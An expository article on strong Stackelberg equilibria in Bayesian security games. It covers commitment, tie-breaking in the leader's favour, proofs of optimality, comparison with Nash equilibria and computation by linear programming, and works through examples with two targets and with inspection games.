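# Strong Stackelberg equilibrium in Bayesian security games: why it is optimal for the leader and why computing it requires the follower's payoffs

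## The game: a leader commits and a follower of unknown type responds

A Stackelberg game is a game theory model with two players, a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it before choosing its own action. The model is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm has an advantage if it can commit to a production quantity before its rival. Since 2007 security agencies have used a version of the model to randomize patrols and checkpoints, with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower.

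In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader does not know which of several possible followers it faces. The usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is the commitment that gives the leader the highest expected payoff when every possible follower chooses its best response and breaks ties in the leader's favor. The standard methods for computing this equilibrium require the follower's payoffs, but a defender rarely knows an attacker's payoffs.

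### Players, strategies and payoffs

A security game is a Stackelberg game between a defender and an attacker. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) define a version in which the defender spreads limited guards over a list of targets and the attacker picks one to attack. Either player can be a group, such as a police force or a terrorist organisation (An and Tambe, *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*).

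Each of the defender's actions is a placement of its guards. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over these placements. The attacker's choice depends on the coverage of each target, which is the probability that a guard is there. If the defender covers targets 1 and 2 on half the days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half, the three targets have coverage 1/2, 1 and 1/2.

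Each player assigns a numerical payoff to every possible outcome. Korzhyk and colleagues need four payoffs per target, one for each side if the attacked target is guarded and one for each side if it is not. They assume that a guard makes an attack better for the defender and worse for the attacker. Because the guards are placed at random, the players compare expected payoffs, which weight each outcome's payoff by its probability. If a target has coverage c, meaning it is guarded with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it is c times its payoff when the target is guarded plus (1 − c) times its payoff when the target is unguarded. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff against the commitment. The follower never needs to randomize because, as Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala point out in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit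 To*, it faces an ordinary one-person decision by the time it moves.

Most security games are not zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss does not equal the other side's gain. Korzhyk and colleagues note that an attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack or the propaganda value of the target, and neither has to matter much to the defender. The defender therefore usually can't work out the attacker's payoffs by flipping the signs of its own, as it could in a zero-sum game, and has to get them from another source. Ties aside, the attacker doesn't need the defender's payoffs, because it can choose its best target from the coverage and its own payoffs.

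### What the follower observes

The attacker in this model knows the guards' mixed strategy, meaning the probability of each patrol plan, but not which plan they will follow that day. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) make this assumption in *Playing Games for Security*. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, by Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), the leader commits to a mixed strategy, chance selects the follower's type, the follower acts, and only then does the leader draw its own action from that strategy.

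Committing to a mixed strategy is different from tossing a coin and then committing to the result, which leaves the leader in a much weaker position. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows this with a small game. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

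If both players move at once, the leader plays U, which gives it a higher payoff than D in either column. The follower's best response is L, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to D, the follower prefers R and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better still by committing to play U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51. The follower still prefers R, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.51 against 0.49 for L, and the leader's expected payoff rises to 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. But if the follower sees the leader's chosen action before it moves, it plays L against U and R against D. The leader then gets 1 or 2, so its expected payoff cannot exceed 2, whatever probabilities it chooses.

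Conitzer's *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual justification for assuming that the attacker knows the probabilities. The defender has to act every day and the attacker does not, so the attacker can watch for a while, and the defender acquires a reputation for a particular distribution. An and Tambe describe the protection of airports and similar sites in this way. The defender may play one mixed strategy for months, and a single attack ends the game.

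This justification does not always hold. Undercover officers are hard to watch, and an attacker may decide that surveillance is not worthwhile. In one of Conitzer's examples, a guard can stand at one visible post or at either of two hidden ones. An observer can learn how often the guard is at the visible post but not how the guard divides the remaining days between the hidden ones, so the defender cannot earn a reputation for that division. In many security games, this problem is less serious. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, the defender's strong Stackelberg strategy is also part of a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game, where the attacker observes nothing. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. However, their theorem concerns one attacker with known payoffs and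 does not automatically extend to several types.

### A game with two targets and two types

A follower type is one possible follower, with its own payoff table. The prior gives the probability the leader assigns to each type. Their effects can be seen in a game small enough to solve by hand.

There are two targets, A and B, and one guard. The guard stands at A with probability c and at B otherwise, so the single number c describes the whole commitment. An attack on a guarded target yields 0 to both sides. The payoffs from an attack on an unguarded target are these:

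| | Unguarded A | Unguarded B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | −4 | −8 |
| Attacker, type 1 (probability 3/4) | 3 | 1 |
| Attacker, type 2 (probability 1/4) | 1 | 3 |

So the defender has more to lose at B, while the attacker it expects to meet most often would rather have A.

For type 1, an attack on A succeeds when the guard is at B, which happens with probability 1 − c, so the expected gain is 3(1 − c). An attack on B succeeds with probability c and has an expected gain of c. Type 1 therefore attacks A as long as 3(1 − c) ≥ c, or c ≤ 3/4. Type 2 attacks A as long as 1 − c ≥ 3c, or c ≤ 1/4. In general, a type that gains a from a successful attack on A and b from one on B switches from A to B at c = a/(a + b), which depends only on the ratio of the two gains.

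The defender's expected payoff is −4(1 − c) from an attack on A and −8c from an attack on B. Below c = 1/4 both types attack A, and the defender gets −4(1 − c). Above c = 3/4 both attack B, and it gets −8c. In between, type 1 attacks A and type 2 attacks B, so the defender has to average over the prior:

3/4 × [−4(1 − c)] + 1/4 × [−8c] = −3 + 3c − 2c = −3 + c.

| Coverage of A | Type 1 attacks | Type 2 attacks | Defender's expected payoff | Payoff from left end to right end |
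|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | A | A | −4(1 − c) | −4 to −3 |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | A | B | −3 + c | −2.75 to −2.25 |
| 3/4 to 1 | B | B | −8c | −6 to −8 |

The defender's payoff jumps at the two coverage levels where an attacker type switches targets. At c = 1/4, type 2 is indifferent because either target gives it an expected payoff of 3/4. The defender expects to lose 3 from an attack on A and 2 from an attack on B, so when type 2, which has probability 1/4, switches from A to B, the defender's payoff rises from −3 to −2.75. At c = 3/4, type 1 is indifferent, and the defender expects to lose 1 from an attack on A and 6 from an attack on B. If coverage of A rises even slightly above 3/4, type 1, which has probability 3/4, switches to B and lowers the defender's payoff by about 3/4 × 5 = 3.75, from −2.25 to −6.

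Jumps like these can occur only when the game is not zero-sum. If each type gained exactly what the defender lost, the defender would be indifferent between two targets whenever the follower was, and the curve would bend at the switching points but not jump. In this game, the defender's payoff at each jump depends on which target the indifferent type picks. The payoff is highest at the jump at c = 3/4, provided that type 1 picks A.

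In the same example, the defender benefits from keeping each day's draw secret. At c = 1/2 its expected payoff is −2.5. If attackers could see where the guard stood each day, both types would always attack the unguarded target, and the defender would lose 8 on half the days and 4 on the rest, an average of 6. Its best plan would then be to leave the guard at B permanently and lose 4 every time.

### Best-response regions

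For a given follower type, the best-response region of an action is the set of commitments to which that action is a best response. For type 1, the region of A runs from c = 0 to c = 3/4 and the region of B from c = 3/4 to c = 1. For type 2, the border is at c = 1/4. Neighbouring regions share their border because both actions are best responses there.

With several types, a response profile lists one action for each type. The profile's region is the overlap of the regions of those actions. The profile in which type 1 attacks A and type 2 attacks B has the region from 1/4 to 3/4. The reverse profile, with type 1 at B and type 2 at A, has an empty region, since c would have to be both at least 3/4 and at most 1/4. That leaves three of the four profiles, one for each row of the table above.

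Larger games work the same way, except that a commitment is then a list of probabilities instead of a single number. Write x_i for the probability of leader action i, and u_θ(i, j) for the payoff to type θ when the leader plays i and the follower plays j. Type θ likes action j at least as well as action k when

Σ_i x_i [u_θ(i, j) − u_θ(i, k)] ≥ 0.

This inequality is linear in the leader's probabilities, so it divides the space of commitments along a flat boundary. The region of j contains the commitments that satisfy the inequality for every rival action k, so Bollini and colleagues describe it as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) similarly defines the region of a whole profile as the intersection of the regions for all the types.

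Letchford and colleagues illustrate the case of a leader with three actions and a single follower type. The possible commitments form a triangle, which straight lines divide into one region per follower action. An arrow in each region shows the direction in which the leader's payoff rises. With several types and a prior, each response profile has its own region. The followers' payoffs alone determine the borders, while the leader's payoffs and the prior determine the arrows. The same geometry holds in real applications, though they are too big to draw. For Los Angeles airport, Jain, Pita and colleagues counted 784 leader actions and up to four attacker types with eight actions each in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security*.

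### What the leader may not know

A leader may not know which follower type it faces, how probable each type is, or what each type's payoffs are. The Bayesian model, as normally stated, covers only the first kind of uncertainty. Paruchuri and colleagues, for instance, start from a payoff table for every type and a known probability of facing each one.

Suppose the defender in the two-target game sets c = 0.7. Its expected payoff is −1.2 against type 1 and −5.6 against type 2. It does not know which type it will face, but weighting the two types by 3/4 and 1/4 gives an average of −2.3, which it can compare with the average at any other c.

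Without a prior, the defender has no weights for averaging its payoff over the follower's types. Let p be the probability of type 1. Between the two switching points, the defender's payoff is −4p + (12p − 8)c, which rises with c if p is above 2/3 and falls if p is below 2/3. A defender who believes p is 3/4 when it is really 1/2 will raise coverage of A instead of lowering it. The switching points don't depend on p. Letchford and colleagues call a game with types but no prior "pre-Bayesian" and judge a commitment in such a game by its worst case.

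If the defender is wrong about a type's payoffs, it can miscalculate when that type switches targets. Suppose type 1 gains 1.5 at an unguarded B, but the defender's table lists 1. Type 1 actually switches at 3/(3 + 1.5) = 2/3, so at c = 0.7 it attacks B, as type 2 does. The defender gets −5.6 instead of the −2.3 it expected, even though its prior and arithmetic were correct.

Modelling unknown payoffs as an unknown type does not remove the need for payoff information. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, follow the usual practice of representing a leader who does not know the follower's payoff table as one who faces a random type, with a prior that may come from the leader's beliefs or from observing a population of followers. A defender unsure whether type 1 gains 1 or 1.5 at B can split type 1 into two types and assign a probability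 to each. But every table on the longer list still contains exact numbers, someone still has to supply the probabilities, and the calculation leaves out any attacker whose table is not on the list. Letchford and colleagues also consider a continuous range of types, but the leader must still know a lower and an upper bound on each follower payoff.

Research on leaders who learn through repeated play has often relaxed the assumption that the leader knows the prior but kept the assumption that the leader knows the payoffs. Bollini and colleagues call the assumption of known payoffs "rather unreasonable in practice", since a defender would have to know the target preferences of every possible attacker.

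## Breaking ties in the leader's favour, and why the result is optimal (1934 to 2010)

Even a leader that knows the prior and every type's payoffs cannot value a commitment without assuming what a follower does when two actions are equally good for it. In the two-target game, coverage c = 3/4 gives the defender −2.25 if the indifferent type 1 attacks A, and −6 if it attacks B. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium is based on the assumption that type 1 attacks A. Game theorists took several decades to show why the leader loses almost nothing in most games by making this assumption, even though an attacker has no reason to favour the defender.

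### From duopoly to inspection games

Ties played no part in von Stackelberg's theory of duopoly. If two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 − x − y, where x is the leader's quantity and y the follower's, the follower earns y(12 − x − y). This has a single peak at y = (12 − x)/2, so the follower has exactly one best reply to each quantity the leader might choose. The leader therefore earns x(12 − x)/2, so it picks x = 6 and makes 18. If the firms chose at the same time, each would produce 4 and make 16.

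Ties appear when the leader randomizes over a finite list of actions. The follower's expected payoff from each of its own actions is then a linear function of the leader's probabilities, and the follower is indifferent wherever the two highest of these functions are equal. The leader's best commitment is often at such a point, because the leader shifts probability in its preferred direction until the follower is about to switch actions.

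Game theorists met this problem early, in studying inspections. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, considered an inspectee who has promised to perform some duty and an inspector who may occasionally check. The inspector can announce a mixed strategy in advance. The inspectee can't answer with a threat, because it can't openly say that it will break its promise. This makes the inspector the leader. Maschler simply assumed that an inspectee who is indifferent between keeping the promise and breaking it does what the inspector prefers.

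In a standard example of an inspection game, the inspectee either complies or cheats. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Inspect** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

An inspection costs the inspector 1 if the inspectee complies. Undetected cheating costs it 10, and catching a cheat reduces that loss to 6.

If both players move at once, the only Nash equilibrium has both of them randomizing, because one player would want to switch from any pair of fixed actions. The inspectee cheats if it expects no inspection, which makes the inspector want to inspect. The inspectee then prefers to comply, and the inspector prefers to save the cost of inspecting. If the inspector inspects with probability p, the inspectee gets 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p from cheating and 0 from complying, so it is indifferent when p = 1/10. If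 the inspectee cheats with probability q, the inspector gets −10q without an inspection and −(1 − q) − 6q = −1 − 5q with one, so it is indifferent when q = 1/5. The inspector's equilibrium payoff is −2.

If the inspector commits to p first, the inspectee cheats when p is below 1/10, and the inspector gets −10 + 4p, which is less than −9.6. When p is above 1/10, the inspectee complies and the inspector gets −p. When p is exactly 1/10, the inspector gets −1/10 if the inspectee complies.

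The inspector inspects one time in ten in both versions, so its payoff rises from −2 to −1/10 only because the inspectee stops cheating. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows the same effect over longer periods. An inspector who leads uses the same randomized schedule as in the simultaneous game, and the inspectee acts legally as long as any inspections remain.

### Why the indifferent inspectee complies

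Maschler's postulate isn't necessary if one treats the commitment and the reply as a single game with two stages. The natural solution is then a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the follower plays a best response to every commitment the leader might make, and the leader chooses its commitment knowing these responses. This requirement alone allows an indifferent inspectee to take either action, since both are best responses, but only one of them leaves the inspector with a best commitment.

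Let r be the probability that the inspectee cheats when p is exactly 1/10. The inspector then gets −0.1 if the inspectee complies and −9.6 if it cheats, which averages −0.1 − 9.5r. If r is above zero, the inspector does better by inspecting slightly more often. At p = 0.1 + ε the inspectee strictly prefers to comply, and the inspector gets −0.1 − ε, which is higher if ε is below 9.5r. A smaller positive ε is always better, so the inspector has no best choice when r is above zero. The only subgame perfect equilibrium therefore has r = 0.

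The leader's 2.49 in Conitzer's example has the same explanation. Committing to U with probability 0.499 yields 2.499, and the payoff approaches 2.5 as the probability approaches one half. At one half the follower is indifferent, but in the unique subgame perfect equilibrium it plays R, so the leader gets exactly 2.5. *Security Games* (Korzhyk, 2013) uses this game to explain that the tie rule is usually adopted to guarantee that an optimal commitment exists.

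Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that the tie is also decisive when inspections can raise false alarms. Their inspector announces a test that misses a violation with probability β and falsely accuses a law-abiding inspectee with probability α. A violator loses b if caught and gains d otherwise, so its expected payoff is −b + (b + d)β. An inspectee that behaves legally loses f from a false alarm, so its expected payoff is −fα. Their general characterization of equilibria leaves open what the inspectee does when these two expected payoffs are equal. They then showed that, if payoffs do not depend on when the alarm comes, the inspector's equilibrium test makes the two equal and the inspectee behaves legally.

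### Strong and weak equilibrium

A cautious leader might prefer to assume that the follower will choose the rational reply that is worst for the leader. Leitmann's *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (1978) takes this pessimistic approach to games in which the follower may have more than one rational reply. A generalized Stackelberg strategy guarantees that the leader's cost will not exceed a certain level, whichever of these replies the follower picks. Later writers often cite Leitmann for the optimistic rule too. Korzhyk and colleagues, for example, cite him for the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

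*Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment*, by Farina, Marchesi and colleagues, traces the strong and weak versions to *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games* (Alj, Breton and Haurie, 1988), which deals with games with several stages. The follower breaks ties to maximize the leader's payoff in the strong version and to minimize it in the weak version. The choice makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because the leader is indifferent whenever the follower is. Conitzer notes that the best mixed strategy to commit to in such a game is the maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff.

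To define both equilibria for several follower types, let μ_θ be the prior probability of type θ and let v_θ(i, j) be the leader's payoff when the leader plays i and type θ plays j. Against a commitment x, in which action i has probability x_i, a reply j by type θ is worth

v_θ(x, j) = Σ_i x_i v_θ(i, j)

to the leader. Let BR_θ(x) be the set of type θ's best responses to x. If every type breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader's expected payoff is

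V(x) = Σ_θ μ_θ max { v_θ(x, j) : j in BR_θ(x) }.

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a commitment x* that maximizes V and a rule that assigns each follower type, for every possible commitment, the best response that the leader prefers. The weak equilibrium has the same definition with "min" in place of "max" inside the braces, and we write W(x) for the resulting payoff.

Farina and colleagues note that a strong equilibrium always exists but a weak one may not. If the inspectee in the inspection game cheats whenever it is indifferent, the inspector gets −9.6 at p = 1/10 but nearly −0.1 at any p slightly above 1/10. The game has no weak equilibrium because the inspector can get as close to −0.1 as it likes but never reach it.

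### Why no commitment can do better

V can jump, as it did in the two-target game, and a function with jumps may not have a maximum. The proof that V has one uses response profiles, each of which lists one action j_θ for each type.

For a fixed profile, the previous section used weak inequalities, one for each type and each rival action, to describe the commitments under which every type's listed action is a best response. The leader's probabilities must also be at least zero and add up to one. Together, this finite set of conditions defines a bounded polytope that includes its borders, where the ties occur.

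If every type plays its listed action within the region, the leader's payoff is Σ_θ μ_θ v_θ(x, j_θ), which is linear in x. A linear function on a non-empty, closed and bounded polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so each profile with a non-empty region has a best commitment.

With n actions and k types there are at most n^k profiles, which is finite but grows quickly enough to make the computation hard. At least one region is non-empty, because every type has a best response to every commitment. The leader can therefore take the largest of the maxima over the non-empty regions, denoted V*, and a commitment x* that achieves it.

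We still need to show that V* is the highest value of V. Under the favourable tie rule, each type plays one best response to any commitment x. These actions form a profile whose region contains x, so V(x) is at most that region's maximum, which is at most V*. At x*, the profile that yields V* is among those the types could play, so V(x*) is at least V*. Therefore V(x*) equals V*, and x* is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium commitment.

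The same comparison proves the stronger result that no commitment gives the leader more than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, even if the types break ties among their best responses in some other way, such as at random or to hurt the leader. As long as every action they play is a best response to x, the leader's payoff is an average over profiles whose regions contain x. None of these profiles gives the leader more than V*, so the average doesn't either.

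This also shows that the leader does at least as well by committing as in simultaneous play. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game with several types, each type plays a best response to the leader's mixed strategy without observing it, so the leader's payoff is at most V*. Korzhyk and colleagues give the argument for a single follower. The leader can always commit to its Nash strategy, and the follower then picks the best response that gives the leader the highest payoff, which is at least as good for the leader as the follower's Nash equilibrium strategy.

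The bound extends to correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither gains by disobeying. If there is a single follower and the mediator recommends j to it, j must be a best response to the probabilities of the leader's actions given that recommendation. If the leader committed to those probabilities, the follower could still play j and the leader would get the same payoff. So the leader's payoff after each recommendation is at most V*, and so is the average over recommendations.

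von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compare the full set of payoffs that a leader can receive in equilibrium with its Nash and correlated payoffs, and find that leading is advantageous. They warn that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. Several follower types do not cause this problem, because only one of them is actually present and it responds to the leader alone. Two followers acting at once would also have to respond to each other.

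### The optimum of the two-target game

In the two-target game, three response profiles have non-empty regions. The commitments lie on a line, so these regions are intervals and their corners are the endpoints.

| Response profile | Coverage of A | Defender's payoff | Highest value | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types attack A | 0 to 1/4 | −4(1 − c) | −3 | c = 1/4 |
| Type 1 attacks A, type 2 attacks B | 1/4 to 3/4 | −3 + c | −2.25 | c = 3/4 |
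| Both types attack B | 3/4 to 1 | −8c | −6 | c = 3/4 |

The largest of the three is −2.25. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the guard stands at A three days in four, type 1 attacks A although it would gain just as much at B, and type 2 attacks B. Coverage of 3/4 appears twice in the last column, with −2.25 and −6, because it belongs to two regions, and the favourable rule selects the higher payoff. Under the opposite rule the defender has no optimum, because its payoff rises towards −2.25 as c approaches 3/4 from below, then drops to −6 at 3/4.

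For comparison, suppose the players move simultaneously. Let a be the overall probability of an attack on A. Guarding A saves the defender 4a and guarding B saves 8(1 − a), so the defender is willing to randomize only if a = 2/3. If c is strictly between 1/4 and 3/4, type 1 attacks A and type 2 attacks B, which makes a equal to 3/4, so the defender would always guard A. At c = 3/4, type 1 is indifferent and can attack A with probability 8/9, which lowers a to 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3. This is the only Bayes-Nash coverage. The defender expects to lose 1 from an attack on A and 6 from an attack on B, so the average payoff is −(2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 6), or about −2.67.

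Here, too, the defender uses the same coverage in both versions of the game. Leading raises the defender's payoff by about 0.42 because type 1 stops attacking B, which it otherwise does one time in nine.

### How the leader can induce the reply it wants

A defender who doesn't trust type 1 to break the tie favourably can set c = 0.74. Type 1 then expects 3 × 0.26 = 0.78 from A and 0.74 from B, so it strictly prefers A. Type 2 still prefers B. The defender gets −2.26, which is 0.01 less than the optimum but doesn't depend on how type 1 breaks a tie.

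This works in general if some commitment y makes every type strictly prefer the action that the equilibrium assigns to it. Let the leader mix a little of y into the optimal commitment:

x_δ = (1 − δ)x* + δy, with δ small and positive.

Each type likes its assigned action at least as much as any other at x*, and strictly prefers it at y. Payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities, so each type also strictly prefers its assigned action at x_δ. With the replies held fixed, the leader loses only δ times the difference between its payoffs at x* and y, which it can make as small as it wants by choosing a small δ. In the two-target game, taking y to be c = 1/2 and δ = 0.04 gives c = 0.74.

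The method fails only if no leader strategy makes every type strictly prefer its assigned action. Farina and colleagues give an example with one follower in their study of small mistakes. The follower can take a sure payoff of 1, which also gives the leader 1, or let the leader choose between two actions. The first gives the leader 10 and the follower 1, and the second gives both of them 0. If the leader commits fully to the first action, the follower is indifferent, and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium gives the leader 10. But the leader can't make the follower strictly prefer to let it choose, because any probability on the second action lowers the follower's expected payoff below 1. If the follower takes the sure payoff, the leader gets 1.

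The example depends on the follower's two payoffs of 1 being exactly equal. If the sure payoff is 0.99, the follower strictly prefers to leave the outcome to the leader, who gets 10. If it is 1.01, the follower always takes it, and the leader gets 1 under either tie rule. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that the optimistic and pessimistic values are the same in generic two-player games, which are those without such coincidences. Their earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), describes the leader's equilibrium payoffs as an interval that shrinks to a single number when the game is generic.

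Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, restate the theorem with the two values written out. The optimistic value is the maximum of V(x) over all commitments. The pessimistic value is the supremum of W(x), the lowest number that W never exceeds, because W may have no maximum. They add that the values coincide for all payoff tables except a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn payoffs avoid the exceptions with probability one. When the values coincide, for any ε above zero the leader has a commitment that secures at least the optimistic value minus ε against every best response. But in a generic game, an optimal commitment that randomizes does not guarantee the optimistic value itself, because the follower always has another best response that is worse for the leader.

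The two values are also equal when there are several types with freely drawn payoffs. For any response profile, we can add the same amount t to every payoff that each type gets from its listed action. If t is very low, the profile's region is empty, and if t is high enough, some commitment makes all the types strictly prefer their listed actions. Only one exact value of t separates these cases, and a random draw almost surely misses it. In real security games the two values may differ, because limits on how guards can move can prevent the defender from making the small shift it needs.

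### What the optimum requires

The proof that V* is the leader's best payoff holds only if the follower observes the commitment, the leader cannot deviate from it, the follower best-responds exactly, and the leader is correct about the payoffs.

Conitzer stresses that commitment must be absolute, because a leader often wants to go back on it. Once the inspectee complies, each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and achieves nothing, so the inspector would rather stop. An inspectee that foresees this will cheat. In the two-target game, if type 1 attacks A and type 2 attacks B whatever happens, the defender would do better to leave the guard at A permanently, for a payoff of −2. In Conitzer's own game, a leader who merely announces D can gain 1 by playing U instead, whichever column the follower picks, so the follower ignores the announcement.

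It is also a strong assumption that the attacker always chooses an exact best response. At c = 0.74, type 1 loses only 0.04 by attacking B instead of A, but this lowers the defender's expected payoff by about 3.66. Moving c slightly away from the border therefore protects the defender against unfavourable ties, but not against an attacker who makes small mistakes.

Even a small error in the payoff table can do the same damage this close to the border. If type 1 gains 1.06 from an unguarded B instead of the listed 1, it attacks B at c = 0.74, and the defender gets −5.92 instead of −2.26.

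### When the attacker does not observe the commitment

An attacker who skips surveillance is playing a simultaneous-move game. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy of that game if guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. They assumed a single attack by one attacker with known payoffs.

Their proof uses a third kind of strategy, one that minimizes the attacker's best-response payoff E, the most the attacker can expect given the coverage. In a security game, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize E. To prove this, Korzhyk and colleagues replace the defender's payoffs with the attacker's payoffs multiplied by −1, which makes the game zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategies are known to minimize E. The attacker's payoffs have not changed, and more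 coverage of a target still helps the defender, so rescaling the probabilities with which the attacker hits each target converts an equilibrium of either game into an equilibrium of the other with the same defender strategy.

Next, suppose that a strong Stackelberg strategy did not minimize E. The defender could then rearrange its guards to cover every target tied for the attacker's favourite slightly more, while keeping those targets the favourites. Extra coverage makes an attack on any of them less harmful to the defender, so the defender would be better off, which contradicts the assumption that its original strategy was optimal. This step needs the condition about subsets because the defender must be able to adjust coverage target by target. With type 1 as the only attacker in the two-target game, E is the larger of 3(1 − c) and c, which is smallest at the strong Stackelberg coverage,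 c = 3/4.

Korzhyk and colleagues also proved that Nash equilibria in these games are interchangeable. If the defender plays its part of one equilibrium and the attacker its part of another, the result is still an equilibrium, so the defender doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker will play. If the guards are identical and each can cover any single target, as at Los Angeles airport, the defender's equilibrium strategy is unique, except in the special case where the attacker's payoff at some guarded target exactly equals the minimum of E. A defender who thinks the attacker observes its strategy with some probability between zero and one can then play the same strategy whatever that probability is.

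US air marshals don't satisfy the condition about subsets, because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could sit out one leg as a civilian, but attackers would have to believe that this marshal would not step in during a hijacking. Korzhyk and colleagues construct a game with four targets, t1 to t4, in which this kind of restriction matters. The only guard covers either t1 and t2 together or t3 and t4 together. The attacker is interested only in t1 and t2, and the defender much prefers an attack on t1, because it gains from that attack even when t1 is unguarded. If the defender covered the first pair too often, the attacker would switch to t2. As leader, the defender therefore covers each pair half the time, the attacker hits t1, and the defender gets 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender has no reason to guard targets that nobody attacks, so it always covers t1 and t2. The attacker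 then hits t2, and the defender gets −2.

Such cases seem to be uncommon when the attacker can hit only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues drew 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. When a guard had to cover two or three targets together, the strong Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and in none once they allowed enough different schedules. The share was much larger when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once. A leader may then guard a very sensitive target to deflect the attack elsewhere, even if the guard would do little to limit the damage from an attack on that target. If the attacker doesn't observe the coverage, the guard has no deterrent effect and is more useful at another target.

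Korzhyk and colleagues do not analyse Bayesian games, and their result no longer holds with a second attacker type. In the two-target game, the strong Stackelberg and Bayes-Nash coverages are both 3/4, but only by coincidence. If type 2 instead gains 1 at either unguarded target, it switches from A to B at c = 1/2. Both types then attack A up to c = 1/2, where the defender gets −4 × 1/2 = −2. The defender gets at most −2.25 between 1/2 and 3/4, as before, and at most −6 beyond 3/4, so the strong Stackelberg coverage is now 1/2.

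The coverage c = 1/2 is not a Bayes-Nash coverage. At c = 1/2, type 1 strictly prefers A, so the probability of an attack on A is at least 3/4 whatever type 2 does. Having the guard at A then saves the defender at least 3, while having it at B saves at most 2, so the defender would deviate from c = 1/2. The only Bayes-Nash coverage is still 3/4, with type 1 attacking A with probability 8/9 and type 2 attacking B. The proof for one attacker fails here because there is no single E to minimize. Type 1's best-response payoff is smallest at c = 3/4 and type 2's at c = 1/2. A defender who faces several types and doubts that they watch its guards may therefore have to choose between the Stackelberg and Bayes-Nash strategies, even when each guard can cover any single target.

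## Several follower types make the computation hard (2006 to 2009)

As the existence proof suggests, the leader can compute an optimal commitment by finding the best commitment for each response profile and then taking the best of these. In *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2006), Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this method is fast when there is only one follower type. They also showed that probably no method stays fast in every game as the number of types grows.

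### One linear programme for each follower action

A linear programme asks for the maximum of a linear function subject to linear constraints. With one follower type, a response profile is a single action. Suppose the leader wants the follower to play action j. As before, x_i is the probability of leader action i, and v(i, j) and u(i, j) are the leader's and the follower's payoffs. The best commitment that makes the follower play j solves this programme, which Letchford and colleagues write out in equivalent form:

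maximize Σ_i x_i v(i, j)

subject to

- Σ_i x_i u(i, j) ≥ Σ_i x_i u(i, k) for every follower action k
- Σ_i x_i = 1
- x_i ≥ 0 for every leader action i

The first constraint makes j a best response, and it is the only part of the programme that contains the follower's payoffs. In the programme, an indifferent follower plays j, as in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader solves one programme per follower action and commits to the solution with the highest value. A programme may have no solution, because no commitment can make a follower play an action that is always worse than another.

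The usual example is the game below, with the leader's payoff first. It is Conitzer's earlier game with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The extra 1 does not change either player's choices, so the leader gets 2 without commitment and 3 by committing to D. To find the best mixed commitment, let x be the probability that the leader plays U. The follower's expected payoff is x from L and 1 − x from R.

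| Programme | Leader's payoff | Constraint | Best x | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower plays L | 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x | x ≥ 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Follower plays R | 4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x | x ≤ 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.5 |

The leader therefore plays U and D with equal probability and gets 3.5.

Now suppose the follower really gains 3 from the top left cell, not 1. It then plays R only if 1 − x ≥ 3x, or x ≤ 1/4. The leader's best commitment is now x = 1/4, with a value of 3.25, although the leader's own payoffs have not changed.

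Algorithms can solve linear programmes in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The whole method therefore takes polynomial time. Letchford and colleagues point out that nothing simpler than linear programming could work in general, because zero-sum games are a special case and solving them is equivalent to linear programming.

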